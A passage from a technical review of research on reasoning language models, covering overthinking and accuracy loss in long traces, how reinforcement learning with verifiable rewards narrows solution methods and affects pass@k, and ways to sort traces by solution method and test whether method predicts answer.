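A hypothetical example shows how more variation can raise a score. Suppose a model is always right on 40 questions out of 100 and always wrong on the other 60. When prompted to keep thinking, it switches to a wrong answer on 10 percent of the questions it had right and to the correct answer on 20 percent of those it had wrong, with the affected questions varying at random from run to run. On average it loses 4 questions and gains 12, so its score rises by 8 points even though its answer to every question has become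 less predictable. The study found that using the same number of tokens to generate several separate traces and take a majority vote worked better than the extra prompt. Because the prompt is inserted text, the result is weaker evidence about what happens when a model reasons at length without being prompted to.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), by several researchers who later worked on error-incoherence, looked for tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. Models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic problems as they reasoned longer, so the researchers built five main tasks designed to provoke a decline and added 15 safety-related ones. They counted a trend only if accuracy changed by more than 2 percent, or the root-mean-square error by more than 0.05, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Tasks known to become harder for larger models showed little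 decline with longer reasoning, which suggests that model size and reasoning length lead to different failures. Because the main tasks were built to produce a decline, they show that one can occur but not how common it is.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that the link between answer length and accuracy depends on whether the question comes with distracting material. The study generated five answers per question, ranked them by length, and compared accuracy at each rank. Without distracting material, longer answers were less accurate on BBQ, a test of social bias, and on BBEH-Mini, a set of hard reasoning problems. They were more accurate on Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, and on TauBench-Retail, which simulates customer service. When the researchers added passages that looked relevant but were not, the models wrote more, and longer answers were less accurate on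 every benchmark and with every model. Because this design compares runs of one question, the distractors may have confused the models and lengthened their reasoning at the same time.

Accuracy can fall without answers becoming less stable. The hypothetical distributions below start from a question that the model answers correctly 90 percent of the time.

| Answer distribution | Accuracy | Run-to-run agreement | Error-incoherence (Brier) |
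|---|---|---|---|
| 90% correct, 10% one wrong answer | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 50% correct, 50% one wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% correct, five wrong answers at 10% each | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 10% correct, 90% one wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

If longer reasoning moved the model from the top row to the bottom one, accuracy would fall sharply but agreement would stay the same, because the model would make the same error consistently. The two middle rows have the same accuracy but differ in how widely the wrong answers scatter. In the third row, the correct answer is still the most common one, so a vote over several runs would recover it.

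Hägele and colleagues point out that earlier studies of declining accuracy did not distinguish consistent from inconsistent errors. Distinguishing them would often require no new experiments. Five answers per question, as in *Lost in the Noise*, are enough to estimate how often two wrong answers match.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models often reach the correct answer, go on reasoning and then abandon it, on both image-based and text-only tests. Drift in the model's argument or a reinterpretation of the image caused this more often than arithmetic slips, which were rarely responsible. An image that is easy to misread could produce the same error in many runs, while drift could plausibly lead to a different answer each time. The study also found that shorter traces did not reduce these harmful changes, so length itself may not cause them.

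The length at which reasoning stops helping also depends on the problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked answer changes on individual problems and found overthinking at around 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. A single fixed limit would therefore let models overthink easy problems or cut off useful reasoning on hard ones.

### Where a trace could have stopped

If much of a long trace contributes nothing to the answer, two traces can differ in length without differing in how the model reached its answer. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the trace was unnecessary for four reasoning models on school arithmetic and competition mathematics. They drew three traces per problem and kept the 1,880 that ended correctly. They then cut each trace after every step, forced the model to answer at each cut, and found the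 earliest cut that gave the right answer. The steps after that point made up 61 to 93 percent of the trace on average, depending on the model and test. Even on the hardest competition problems, they made up 46 to 85 percent.

In six of the eight combinations of model and test, at least half of the correct traces needed only their opening step. This probably reflects how easy the problems were as much as how the models reasoned, since another study, described below, found that six reasoning models answered 69 percent of the MATH500 questions correctly with no reasoning at all. The measure also takes the earliest correct answer, even if the model would have answered differently at the next cut, and it leaves out incorrect traces.

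Zhai and colleagues also sorted all of each model's traces on the competition problems into ten groups by length.

| Model | Accuracy, shortest tenth | Accuracy, best tenth | Accuracy, longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 93% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84% | 91% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 84% | 93% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93% | 100% | 84% |

Each group pools traces from different problems, so difficulty accounts for some of the decline, and perhaps most of it. The researchers interpret an unusually long trace from DeepSeek-R1 or the model distilled from it as a sign that the model is struggling. QwQ and Qwen3 write long traces for all problems, so length is a weaker sign of struggle in those models.

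Zhai and colleagues attribute long traces to training that rewards correct answers regardless of length. In their mathematical model, a trace needs K successful steps and each attempt succeeds with probability p. They claim to prove that no policy with a finite expected length is optimal. This looks too strong, because a policy that stops at the K-th success always earns the reward and takes K/p attempts on average, which is finite. The theorem must therefore also assume that a model can't detect when it has succeeded. The weaker claim that such a reward gives a model no incentive to stop early still holds.

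Successful steps can't be undone in this model, so longer reasoning only makes the final answer more accurate and more stable. The model may help explain why traces are long, but it can't explain why some of them abandon a correct answer.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured how much accuracy is lost this way. They gave six reasoning models 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming, and sampled 16 traces per question from each model. They cut each trace about every 256 tokens and forced the model to answer 16 times at each cut. On average, 64.3 percent of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9.0 points below that peak.

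A larger share of tokens after the peak did not mean a larger loss. The models wrote 79 percent of their tokens after the peak on MATH500 but lost only 1.8 points, while on GPQA they wrote 61 percent after the peak and lost 17 points. Long stretches of idle reasoning are mostly harmless on problems the models can solve reliably. The losses are concentrated on tests where their answers are already less certain.

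Part of the 9-point loss is an artefact of picking the best of many noisy measurements. Suppose a forced answer is right half the time at each of 32 cuts, about the number in a trace of average length, so further reasoning changes nothing. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut would look about 75 percent accurate, and the trace would appear to lose 25 points by the end. Guan and colleagues saw this effect in their own data, where the average loss fell from 11.1 points with 4 answers per cut to 9.0 with all 16. It would presumably shrink further with more answers. Their confidence interval of 8.4 to 9.7 points does not account for this bias, because it treats the measured accuracy at each cut as exact.

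Their comparison of stopping rules gives a more cautious estimate. With full reasoning, the forced answers were right 72.3 percent of the time. Choosing the best token limit for each question in hindsight, and using it for all 16 of that question's traces, raised this to about 76 percent. Choosing the best stopping point separately for each trace raised it to about 81 percent, but that choice can benefit much more from random variation. Even the 4-point gain is optimistic, since nobody can know the best limit in advance, and the practical stopping methods the researchers tried did worse than both hindsight choices.

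Some of the gap between the two rules may still be real, because runs of the same question varied. Two traces of a question from the same model differed on average by 20 percentage points in the share of tokens after the peak and by 10 points in the loss of accuracy. Measurement noise inflates these differences too, but they suggest that one run may be past its peak at a length where another has not yet reached its own.

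## How training on checkable answers narrows the spread

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the training that gives reasoning models their long traces, also makes their runs more alike. It does this mainly by making correct answers more frequent. But it also makes some ways of reaching an answer rarer, including ways that work, and it can make a model's runs more alike on questions it gets wrong.

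### How the reward thins out the routes

Many developers use an RLVR algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each trace relative to a group of traces, often eight, for the same question. A correct trace has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each trace's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If three of the eight traces are correct, each correct trace scores about 1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in traces with positive scores and lowers it for those in traces with negative scores.

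A route that none of the eight traces takes gets no credit, even if it would have worked. If all eight traces are wrong, every score is zero and the question has no influence on the update. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* that only the easier questions then change the model, which can lower its success rate on the hard question even further.

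Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem either by algebra, which succeeds 60 percent of the time, or by working backwards, which succeeds 50 percent of the time. At first it takes each route in half of its runs. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, derive the exact gradient for a simplified case of this kind, in which success rates stay fixed and training changes only the choice of route. Each route b has a score that determines its share of runs, q_b, just as raw scores determine token probabilities. A training step changes the score in proportion to

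q_b × (μ_b − μ̄),

where μ_b is the route's success rate and μ̄ is the average success rate over all runs.

At the start the average success rate is 0.55, so the score for algebra rises by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and the score for working backwards falls by the same amount. The average then climbs towards 0.6 and stays above the 0.5 success rate of working backwards, so every later step moves more runs to algebra. Working backwards eventually disappears, even though it solves the problem half the time, because algebra does slightly better.

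The loss hardly matters on these problems, but it can matter on others. Suppose some problems can be solved only by working backwards, which again succeeds 50 percent of the time, and the model chooses its route for them in the same way. The table shows training with the exact gradient and a step size of 1. Pass@256 is the probability that at least one of 256 runs is correct.

| Training steps | Runs that work backwards | Success on ordinary problems | Success where only working backwards helps | Pass@256 where only working backwards helps |
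|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | 25% | 100% |
| 66 | 10% | 59% | 5% | 100% |
| 540 | 1% | 59.9% | 0.5% | 72% |
| 5,060 | 0.1% | 60.0% | 0.05% | 12% |

Real RLVR need not narrow the spread this much. It can teach a model to make fewer mistakes on both routes, and the standard form of GRPO also includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) cites a known result that, with this penalty, all correct traces keep their original proportions to one another at the ideal end point. In the toy case, 30 percent of runs are correct by algebra and 25 percent by working backwards, so a model that reached the ideal under a weak penalty would be right almost every time and would still work backwards in 45 percent of its runs.

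Training falls short of the ideal partly because the groups are small. Li and colleagues simulated two sets of correct responses with the same reward and the same starting probability. With groups of 8, 16 or 32 samples, the two sets' probabilities drifted apart by chance, generally more so in smaller groups. They then ran 900 trials, some with unequal starting probabilities. In 832 of them, one set became so rare that a group would contain fewer than one example of it on average, and only 2.6 percent of those sets recovered within 200 updates. Some developers also leave the penalty out, as Zhou and Li did in their training run.

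### Pass@k and the dispute over sharpening

For a question with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions. Raising p on a question raises its pass@k, so average pass@k can fall while average pass@1 rises only if training raises p on some questions and lowers it on others. If one problem in twenty in the toy case can be solved only by working backwards, pass@1 rises from 53.5 to 57 percent over the 5,060 steps, while pass@256 falls from 100 to about 96 percent.

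After RLVR, a model often does better than its base model on a single attempt, but the base model catches up or overtakes it when both get hundreds of attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this pattern prominent and took it as evidence that RLVR only makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent, without extending what the model can do. The ProRL paper, which introduced a method for unusually long RLVR training, replied that the pattern appears only in specialised domains where the base model was already well trained.

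*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared which questions models solved before and after training, mostly with thousands of attempts at each question. All eight trained models lost more questions than they gained. Out of about 3,400 questions, one ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never solved and failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the reply from ProRL's developers, but so were 113 of the losses. The imbalance was smaller in larger models. One model with 14 billion parameters gained 16 questions and lost 23, a difference that could easily be chance.

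When k is very large, lucky guesses also raise the score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so if one run in ten ended in a random guess, 8,192 runs would include the correct answer by luck about 56 percent of the time. A model that stopped guessing would lose these successes without losing any ability. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 93.3 percent of problems within 8,192 attempts and a ProRL model solved 83.3 percent, a difference of three problems out of 30. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false successes can affect results at this scale.

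There is also evidence that RLVR does more than make a model's existing solutions more frequent. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on its own correct solutions, which ought to match the effect of RLVR if that were all RLVR did. The model's accuracy on new problems rose from 62.6 to 63.4 percent. Fine-tuning the same model on solutions from its RLVR-trained version raised accuracy to 74.2 percent, so the trained version was writing better solutions than the original.

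### Training past the useful point

Suqin Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the falling pass@k to continued training on questions that the model already solves often enough. A small increase in a question's success rate p raises its pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. For k = 256, this factor is 198 at p = 0.001 and practically zero at p = 1/8. One correct trace in a group of eight suggests a success rate near 1/8, so more training on that question can add almost nothing to pass@256. Most questions that could still raise pass@256 have eight wrong traces, and such groups have no effect on training under GRPO.

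The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems for 20 epochs. The share of groups with seven or eight correct traces grew from 16 to 64 percent, so the model spent most of its later training on problems it already solved almost every time. Between the fifth epoch and the last, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

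The same experiment shows why falling pass@k is weak evidence that RLVR teaches nothing new. Suqin Yuan and colleagues tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solved. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with eight wrong traces, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks. They tested only one model size on one training set, but Wu and colleagues also found gains hidden by larger losses.

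### Where in the trace the routes disappear

Zhou and Li asked whether a trained model can no longer carry out the solutions that disappear or just no longer starts them. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, two solutions are 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every valid solution, so the researchers could measure coverage, the share of these solutions that appeared in at least one of 320 runs.

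They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and tested it on 150 new puzzles.

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Coverage rose at first because the untrained model rarely wrote answers in the required format. From step 50 to step 275 of PPO training, coverage fell by two thirds while pass@1 rose more than fivefold. In a separate model trained with GRPO, coverage fell from 0.467 to 0.268 as pass@1 rose from 0.121 to 0.429. Harder puzzles dropping out cannot explain the whole decline, because coverage still fell from 0.564 to 0.286 on the 58 puzzles that the PPO model solved at both step 50 and step 275.

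The probability of solving a puzzle through a particular opening is the probability of choosing that opening multiplied by the probability of finishing correctly after it. To see which of the two had fallen, Zhou and Li took 1,530 valid solutions and computed the probability the model gave each token at training steps 25 and 275. Before the first arithmetic operation, the log-probability per token fell by 4.50, which makes each token about 90 times less probable on average. In the rest of the solution it fell by only 0.28, a factor of 1.3. The corresponding falls for the GRPO model were 8.08 and 0.71.

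The researchers then wrote the opening themselves, for example "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model continue. At step 275, the PPO model completed a valid solution with the chosen opening in 21.2 percent of runs, compared with 1.8 percent when it had to find the opening itself. Part of this gain is due to the test's prompt. Without a supplied opening, the model found any valid solution in only 6.0 percent of the test runs, compared with 28.5 percent of its ordinary runs.

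More convincing evidence comes from 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 runs at step 275. Given one of these openings, the model finished correctly 52.9 percent of the time at step 275, compared with 47.5 percent at step 50. It could still complete these solutions but had stopped starting them. Training had therefore nearly eliminated the opening as a point where runs diverge.

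In Countdown, only six to ten tokens of calculation follow the opening, which leaves far fewer chances for later mistakes than a long chain of thought does. Zhou and Li therefore also tested models trained on mathematics problems, starting each one with a first calculation that the base model had used and the trained model had not. With these openings, the trained models reached a correct answer 85 percent of the time on school arithmetic and 71 percent on competition problems. On long problems, mistakes after the opening also reduced accuracy.

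### Training that keeps more routes

Zhou and Li found that the late Countdown model's variety was hard to restore. Asking it for a different method raised coverage only from 0.111 to 0.125, and raising the temperature to 1 gave coverage of 0.127 with slightly lower accuracy. Blending some of its later layers with their weights from step 50 raised coverage to 0.152 without lowering accuracy, but this was still far below the early model's coverage.

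Preventing the loss may be easier than reversing it. Zhou and Li compared two models. A Qwen model went straight from its base version to RLVR, while OLMo-3 went through two stages before RLVR: supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks for models with 7 billion parameters. The last column shows how much the first calculation varied across runs, with higher values meaning more variety.

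| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Entropy of first calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base | 0.379 | 0.754 | 1.063 |
| Qwen after RLVR | 0.510 | 0.760 | 0.744 |
| OLMo-3 after supervised fine-tuning | 0.447 | 0.781 | 1.189 |
| OLMo-3 after DPO | 0.508 | 0.784 | 1.269 |
| OLMo-3 after RLVR | 0.613 | 0.828 | 1.137 |

OLMo-3 kept nearly all of its early variety, and its pass@64 rose. The comparison shows that RLVR can raise accuracy without a large loss of variety, but it doesn't show that the stages were responsible, since the two families also differ in their training data and in many other ways. In Countdown, the researchers also fine-tuned a model on several worked solutions to each puzzle. That model reached a coverage of 0.709 with a pass@1 of 0.333, but the method requires a program or person to supply all the solutions.

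Suqin Yuan and colleagues propose two remedies based on their account of overtraining. The first is to stop training early. On a set of olympiad problems, stopping after 5 passes through the data instead of 20 gave a pass@256 of 77.4 percent instead of 73.7 percent, but lowered pass@1 by about two points. The second, Bayesian Boundary Gating, uses the number of correct traces in a group to estimate how much a question can still add to pass@k, and skips questions that can add almost nothing. In their experiments, this meant training only on questions with at most three correct traces out of eight. On the olympiad problems, the method kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5 percent and raised pass@1 from 28.5 to 37.1 percent. GRPO reached a higher pass@1 of 39.6 percent.

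Li and colleagues store varied correct traces from the base model and train on them again whenever the model becomes less likely to produce them than it was at the start. With a half-billion-parameter model, average pass@8 over six benchmarks was 46.9 percent, compared with 45.4 for GRPO, and pass@1 was almost identical. Most of the 1.5-point gain comes from three extra problems solved on a test with only 40, so the evidence is weak.

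### Fewer routes and fewer answers

A model can stop using some methods of solving a problem without its answers changing. Zhou and Li give the example of a school problem about a baker's cookies, where the answer is 50. The base model solved it in 59 of 64 runs, and in 10 of these it worked backwards from the final number of cookies. After RLVR, no run worked backwards and 53 set up the same equation. Counting final answers would show at most a small gain in accuracy, since both methods lead to 50.

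Training can also narrow the spread of answers while making the text less predictable. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question and measured the entropy of the next token at each step and of the final answers. In the ProRL model, answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, roughly equivalent to going from 3.7 equally likely answers to 1.9, as accuracy rose from 54.5 to 65.4 percent. Over the same training, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52. Token entropy also rose in a 32-billion-parameter model but fell in several others, while answer entropy fell in every model and on every benchmark. Some of the fall in answer entropy may come from more runs finishing, because the measure counts incomplete responses as a separate answer.

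When a model stops using a method, its answers change on some questions but not on others. The two methods for the conference question give different answers, so a model that stops using one method also stops giving that method's answer. On the cookie problem, the answers stay the same, and only someone who reads the traces and can tell different methods from different wording will see the change.

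### When the model is wrong

Greater accuracy largely explains why runs agree more after training on questions the model gets right, but it doesn't explain higher agreement on questions the model gets wrong. Pass@k can't detect higher agreement among wrong answers because it depends only on how many runs are right.

*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example in which twelve of a question's recorded responses, apparently out of twenty, are wrong. A majority vote among nine recorded responses drawn at random is right 20.5 percent of the time if the twelve wrong responses all agree and 97.8 percent of the time if they all differ, although pass@k is the same in both cases.

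Kim and colleagues ran two small Qwen models 256 times per question before and after RLVR and computed the entropy of the final answers. Entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model never or almost never got right. RLVR barely raised the success rate on these questions, so most of the added agreement there must have been on wrong answers. The researchers say that training often led the models to concentrate on incorrect responses to hard questions. Lower entropy doesn't show that a model settled on a single wrong answer, since entropy would also fall if ten wrong answers became three. Because the models were small, the size of the effect in current reasoning models remains unknown.

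RLVR never rewards those wrong answers, and under GRPO a group of eight wrong traces has no effect on the model. The concentration is therefore probably a side effect of training on other questions. A model that learns to start most problems one way will start the hard ones that way too, and if this leads to a particular mistake, it will make that mistake more consistently. Some algorithms, including the one Suqin Yuan and colleagues adapted, do penalise every trace in an all-wrong group. They should work against this concentration, since more frequent wrong answers receive more of the penalty.

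Suppose a model never solves a certain question and spreads its runs evenly over five wrong answers. Run-to-run agreement is 0.2. If training moves 90 percent of runs to one of those answers and leaves 10 percent on another, agreement rises to 0.82 while accuracy stays at zero. Error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variation between runs, falls from 0.4 to 0.09.

### What agreement is worth after training

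Run-to-run agreement can therefore come from training. If the answer key for the conference question is 7, RLVR will push a model that starts at 70/30 towards answering 7 in nearly every run. If the key had counted both end days, RLVR would have pushed it towards 8. The agreement reflects the convention used in the key, and the model need not have compared the two conventions and preferred one.

RLVR rewards only the accepted answer, even when a question has several reasonable ones. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) instead trained models to give sets of answers. On a medical test, these models recovered significantly more of the diagnoses a doctor should consider than models trained to give one answer. The single-answer models may still have been able to produce those alternatives, just as the Countdown model could still finish openings it no longer used. If so, their agreement on one diagnosis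 would be weak evidence that they had considered and ruled out the others.

Agreement between runs after RLVR can still be good evidence that an answer is correct. Training with reliable answer keys rewards correct answers, and the accuracy gains in these studies are real. But agreement is stronger evidence when the runs use different methods, because runs that all use the same method may share the same flaw. If training has left the model with one method, supplying the opening of an abandoned one, as Zhou and Li did, would make the runs somewhat more independent.

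Agreement between runs is weakest as evidence of correctness when agreement is itself the reward. Some developers who lack an answer key train the model on its own majority answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes a study in which, at the start of training, only 37 percent of the majority answers were correct but 92 percent of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong majority. If wrong answers are not scattered in this way, training makes the model repeat its most common mistake. The review reports that methods for stabilising such training without an outside check cannot correct a systematically wrong consensus.

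## Telling different solution methods from wording and slips

When one run answers 7 days for the conference and another answers 8, the two traces may count days differently, or one may contain a slip. Telling which requires sorting traces by solution method, the central idea a trace uses to try to solve the problem, regardless of wording or notation. A program can list the valid solutions to the Countdown puzzle but not to most questions, so people have to decide what counts as one method and then apply that decision to many long traces.

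### What counts as the same method

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, define a strategy as a shared mathematical plan, invariant (a quantity that stays fixed throughout the problem), decomposition or substitution. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, define two correct solutions as taking different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools (algebra or geometry), in how they set up the problem (an auxiliary function or direct substitution), or in their viewpoint (coordinates or classical geometric argument).

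A change of notation alone does not make a new method. If one trace writes a line as y = mx + b, another writes it as mx − y + b = 0, and both substitute it into the equation of a circle, they use the same method. But it is not always clear whether two solutions differ in notation or in viewpoint. Lee and colleagues count treating a slope as a ratio and treating it as an angle as different viewpoints, though a stricter reader might call them two ways of writing one idea. Their rule of thumb is that two solutions usually count as one method if the same sentence explains why both work.

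That rule could fail on the conference question. A reader who ignores small differences in execution might merge "subtract the dates" with "subtract the dates and add one" because their explanations are nearly the same, even though the answers differ only by that extra day. When the aim is to explain different answers, it makes sense to count a deliberate difference in interpretation as a difference in method. The label then has to come from the trace's reason for counting or not counting both end days, not from its answer, because otherwise the method would predict the answer by definition.

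A model can also try two methods in one trace. Suppose it subtracts the dates, gets 7, notes that the conference is open on both end days, and answers 8. The label is meant to explain the answer, so it should name the method that produced it, here counting both end days. The abandoned attempt is worth recording separately because it shows that the model could have stopped at 7. If the second method only checks the first and gives the same number, a single label leaves out one of the methods.

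### Why similar text is a poor guide

The way to sort traces that takes the least compute is to compare their text, either by counting shared word sequences or by comparing embeddings. Lee and colleagues tested both on pairs of correct solutions that people had labelled as using the same approach or different ones. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant (the part of the quadratic formula that shows how many solutions an equation has) with different algebra, and a third used another idea in similar notation. Both measures rated the two discriminant solutions as less similar than the pair with different ideas.

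The researchers trace such errors to two features of mathematical writing. First, correct solutions share a lot of material whatever their approach, such as restated conditions, common setup steps and the answer format. The median word overlap among correct solutions to a problem was 61.2 percent, and both measures became much worse at telling approaches apart on problems with more overlap than that. Second, rewording makes solutions with the same approach look different. When the researchers generated paraphrases that kept the approach, even small local changes pushed same-approach pairs further apart than the original different-approach pairs.

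More elaborate measures had similar limitations. Lee and colleagues compared five of them on sets of four solutions. All five usually distinguished sets with one approach from sets with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. One measure uses a language model to break each solution into steps and then compares the steps. It did no better on pairs of solutions than counting shared word pairs.

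Training a model to increase a surface measure of variety makes the problem worse. One version of RLVR gives extra reward for textual differences between correct solutions. Textual variety rose during the later part of training, but 80.6 percent of the rise came from greater variation among solutions that used the same approach. The expected number of approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 in the base model to 1.52. It was 1.79 with ordinary GRPO, but the difference between the two training methods was within the noise over three training seeds.

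### Sorting traces with a language model

A language model can group responses by solution method rather than wording. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6-Luna to summarise the final approach of each response, then GPT-6.1-Sol to sort all the summaries for a problem into strategies. They shuffled the summaries and hid which trained model had written each response and whether it was correct. Because the summaries cover only the final approach, a trace that tries two methods is labelled with the method that produced its answer.

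Summarising removes most of the shared material before the comparison, but the summary can still reveal the answer. If a summary ends with "and gets 8", the sorting model may group traces by answer instead of by method. Summaries used to test whether the method predicts the answer should therefore leave out all numerical results.

Lee and colleagues skipped the summaries and gave full solutions to GPT-5.2 in three steps:

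1. The model sorts the solutions in batches of at most eight.
2. The researchers take one representative from each group, and the model sorts the representatives.
3. Every solution joins the final group of its representative.

The small batches keep the reading manageable, but if the model wrongly groups two solutions in the first step, later steps can't separate them. In early trials with a simple prompt, the model also separated solutions that differed only in notation or an extra verification step. The final prompt lists differences to ignore and has the model check every pair of groups before it finishes.

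### Sorting traces by distance

Fu and colleagues used embeddings to group correct traces by solution method, so they could compare a model trained with GRPO to one trained with a variant that gives extra reward to unlikely correct traces. For each problem, they removed the final-answer portion of every correct trace, embedded the rest, and measured the cosine distance between every two traces. Each trace started as its own group. The program repeatedly merged the two groups whose members were closest on average, until the closest remaining groups were further apart than a fixed threshold. Before comparing the two models, the researchers chose one threshold for all problems, using human "same" or "different" labels on a separate set of pairs.

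Removing the answer from the traces is essential for testing the groups against the answers. Removing only its final statement probably isn't enough, because a long trace often mentions its result several times before the end. This was a small risk for Fu and colleagues, who studied only correct traces, but runs whose answers split between 7 and 8 would need the answer removed more thoroughly.

### How well the sorting matches human judgement

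Fu and colleagues had two university mathematicians label 600 pairs of traces as using the same strategy or different ones, without knowing which model had written them. The two reached a Cohen's κ of 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On pairs not used to set the threshold, the program had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84. Presumably "same strategy" was the target label, in which case people agreed with 88 percent of the program's "same strategy" labels, and the program found 84 percent of the pairs that people had given that label.

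| Study | What people judged | Agreement between people | Program or model against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 600 pairs of mathematics traces | κ = 0.82 | Precision 0.88, recall 0.84 |
| Lee and colleagues | 80 pairs of correct solutions | 80% (κ about 0.6) | 85% agreement |

The κ of about 0.6 for Lee and colleagues is an estimate. They chose equal numbers of same-approach and different-approach pairs, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. With observed agreement of about 0.8, κ is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Their annotators agreed on 91 percent of pairs in algebra but 67 percent in geometry and in counting and probability.

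GPT-5.2 matched the human labels on 85 percent of pairs overall. It differed from the annotators on only 2 of the 64 pairs where they agreed, but on the 16 disputed pairs, which the researchers had settled themselves, it matched only 6, no better than chance. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also reached 85 percent overall, and the main conclusions held with either model. A judge that measures variety well can still be a poor training target. When the researchers rewarded a model for variety as counted by another judge, the number of approaches fell by 18 percent according to that judge and by 38 percent according to GPT-5.2.

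The two studies seem to disagree about embeddings, which did poorly for Lee and colleagues and well for Fu and colleagues. This could be partly because Lee and colleagues selected problems that allow at least three approaches, while the models in Fu and colleagues' study averaged between two and three strategies per problem. Precision also depends on how many of the pairs share a strategy. If 70 percent did, a program that called every pair "same" would have a precision of 0.70. The safest course for a new set of questions is to label a sample of pairs by hand and check the sorting against those labels.

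Both validations used only correct solutions, but a study of changing answers also has to classify wrong ones. Yeo and colleagues did label wrong responses, which can be harder because a confused trace may have no single plan to identify.

Some reasoning does not divide neatly into methods. In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose a variable on which to split a logical formula into two easier cases. A language model then labeled 388 of its traces by the rule of thumb behind the choice, such as taking the variable that occurs most often or the one that leaves two balanced cases. It applied the seven most common labels 808 times in total, or about two labels per trace. Two human experts named the main rule in 50 of the traces, and their agreement with each other (κ) was only 0.37. The labeling model's agreement with each of them was 0.45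 and 0.48.

The researchers attribute the low agreement to traces that invoke several rules at once. One variable can satisfy several rules, so a trace may cite them all without any one of them deciding the choice. Part of the model's training data also consisted of explanations that another model had written for choices already made, which would encourage lists of reasons. Erata and colleagues therefore based their variability findings on the variable chosen, not the labels. After supervised fine-tuning, agreement between runs on the first variable fell from about 70 to 12 percent. This large drop doesn't show whether the runs differed in method.

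### Does the method predict the answer?

Once the traces are labeled by method, the main test is whether the method helps predict the answer. Suppose a model answers a question 20 times and uses two different methods across the traces.

| | Answer X | Answer Y | Entropy of the answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Method 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.72 |
| All runs | 11 | 9 | 0.99 |

Without the method, the answer is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss, with an entropy of 0.99 bits. Each method accounts for half of the runs, so the average entropy that remains once the method is known is (0.47 + 0.72)/2 = 0.60 bits. The share of answer entropy explained by method is

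(H(answer) − H(answer | method)) / H(answer) = (0.99 − 0.60)/0.99 ≈ 40 percent.

If the answers differ only because the methods differ, this share is close to 100 percent. If they differ only through slips that are equally common in both methods and lead to the same wrong answers, it is close to zero. In the example, both causes contribute and the share is 40 percent, which is a stronger relation than it may sound. Always guessing X would be right in 11 of the 20 runs, while guessing the usual answer for each run's method would be right in 17.

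### Small samples exaggerate the share

The estimated share is too high on average, because small groups look less varied than they are. Two tosses of a fair coin land on the same side half the time, which gives an estimated entropy of 0 bits when the true value is 1. The estimate for all 20 runs is also too low on average, but by less. Splitting the runs into methods therefore lowers the estimated entropy even if the labels are meaningless.

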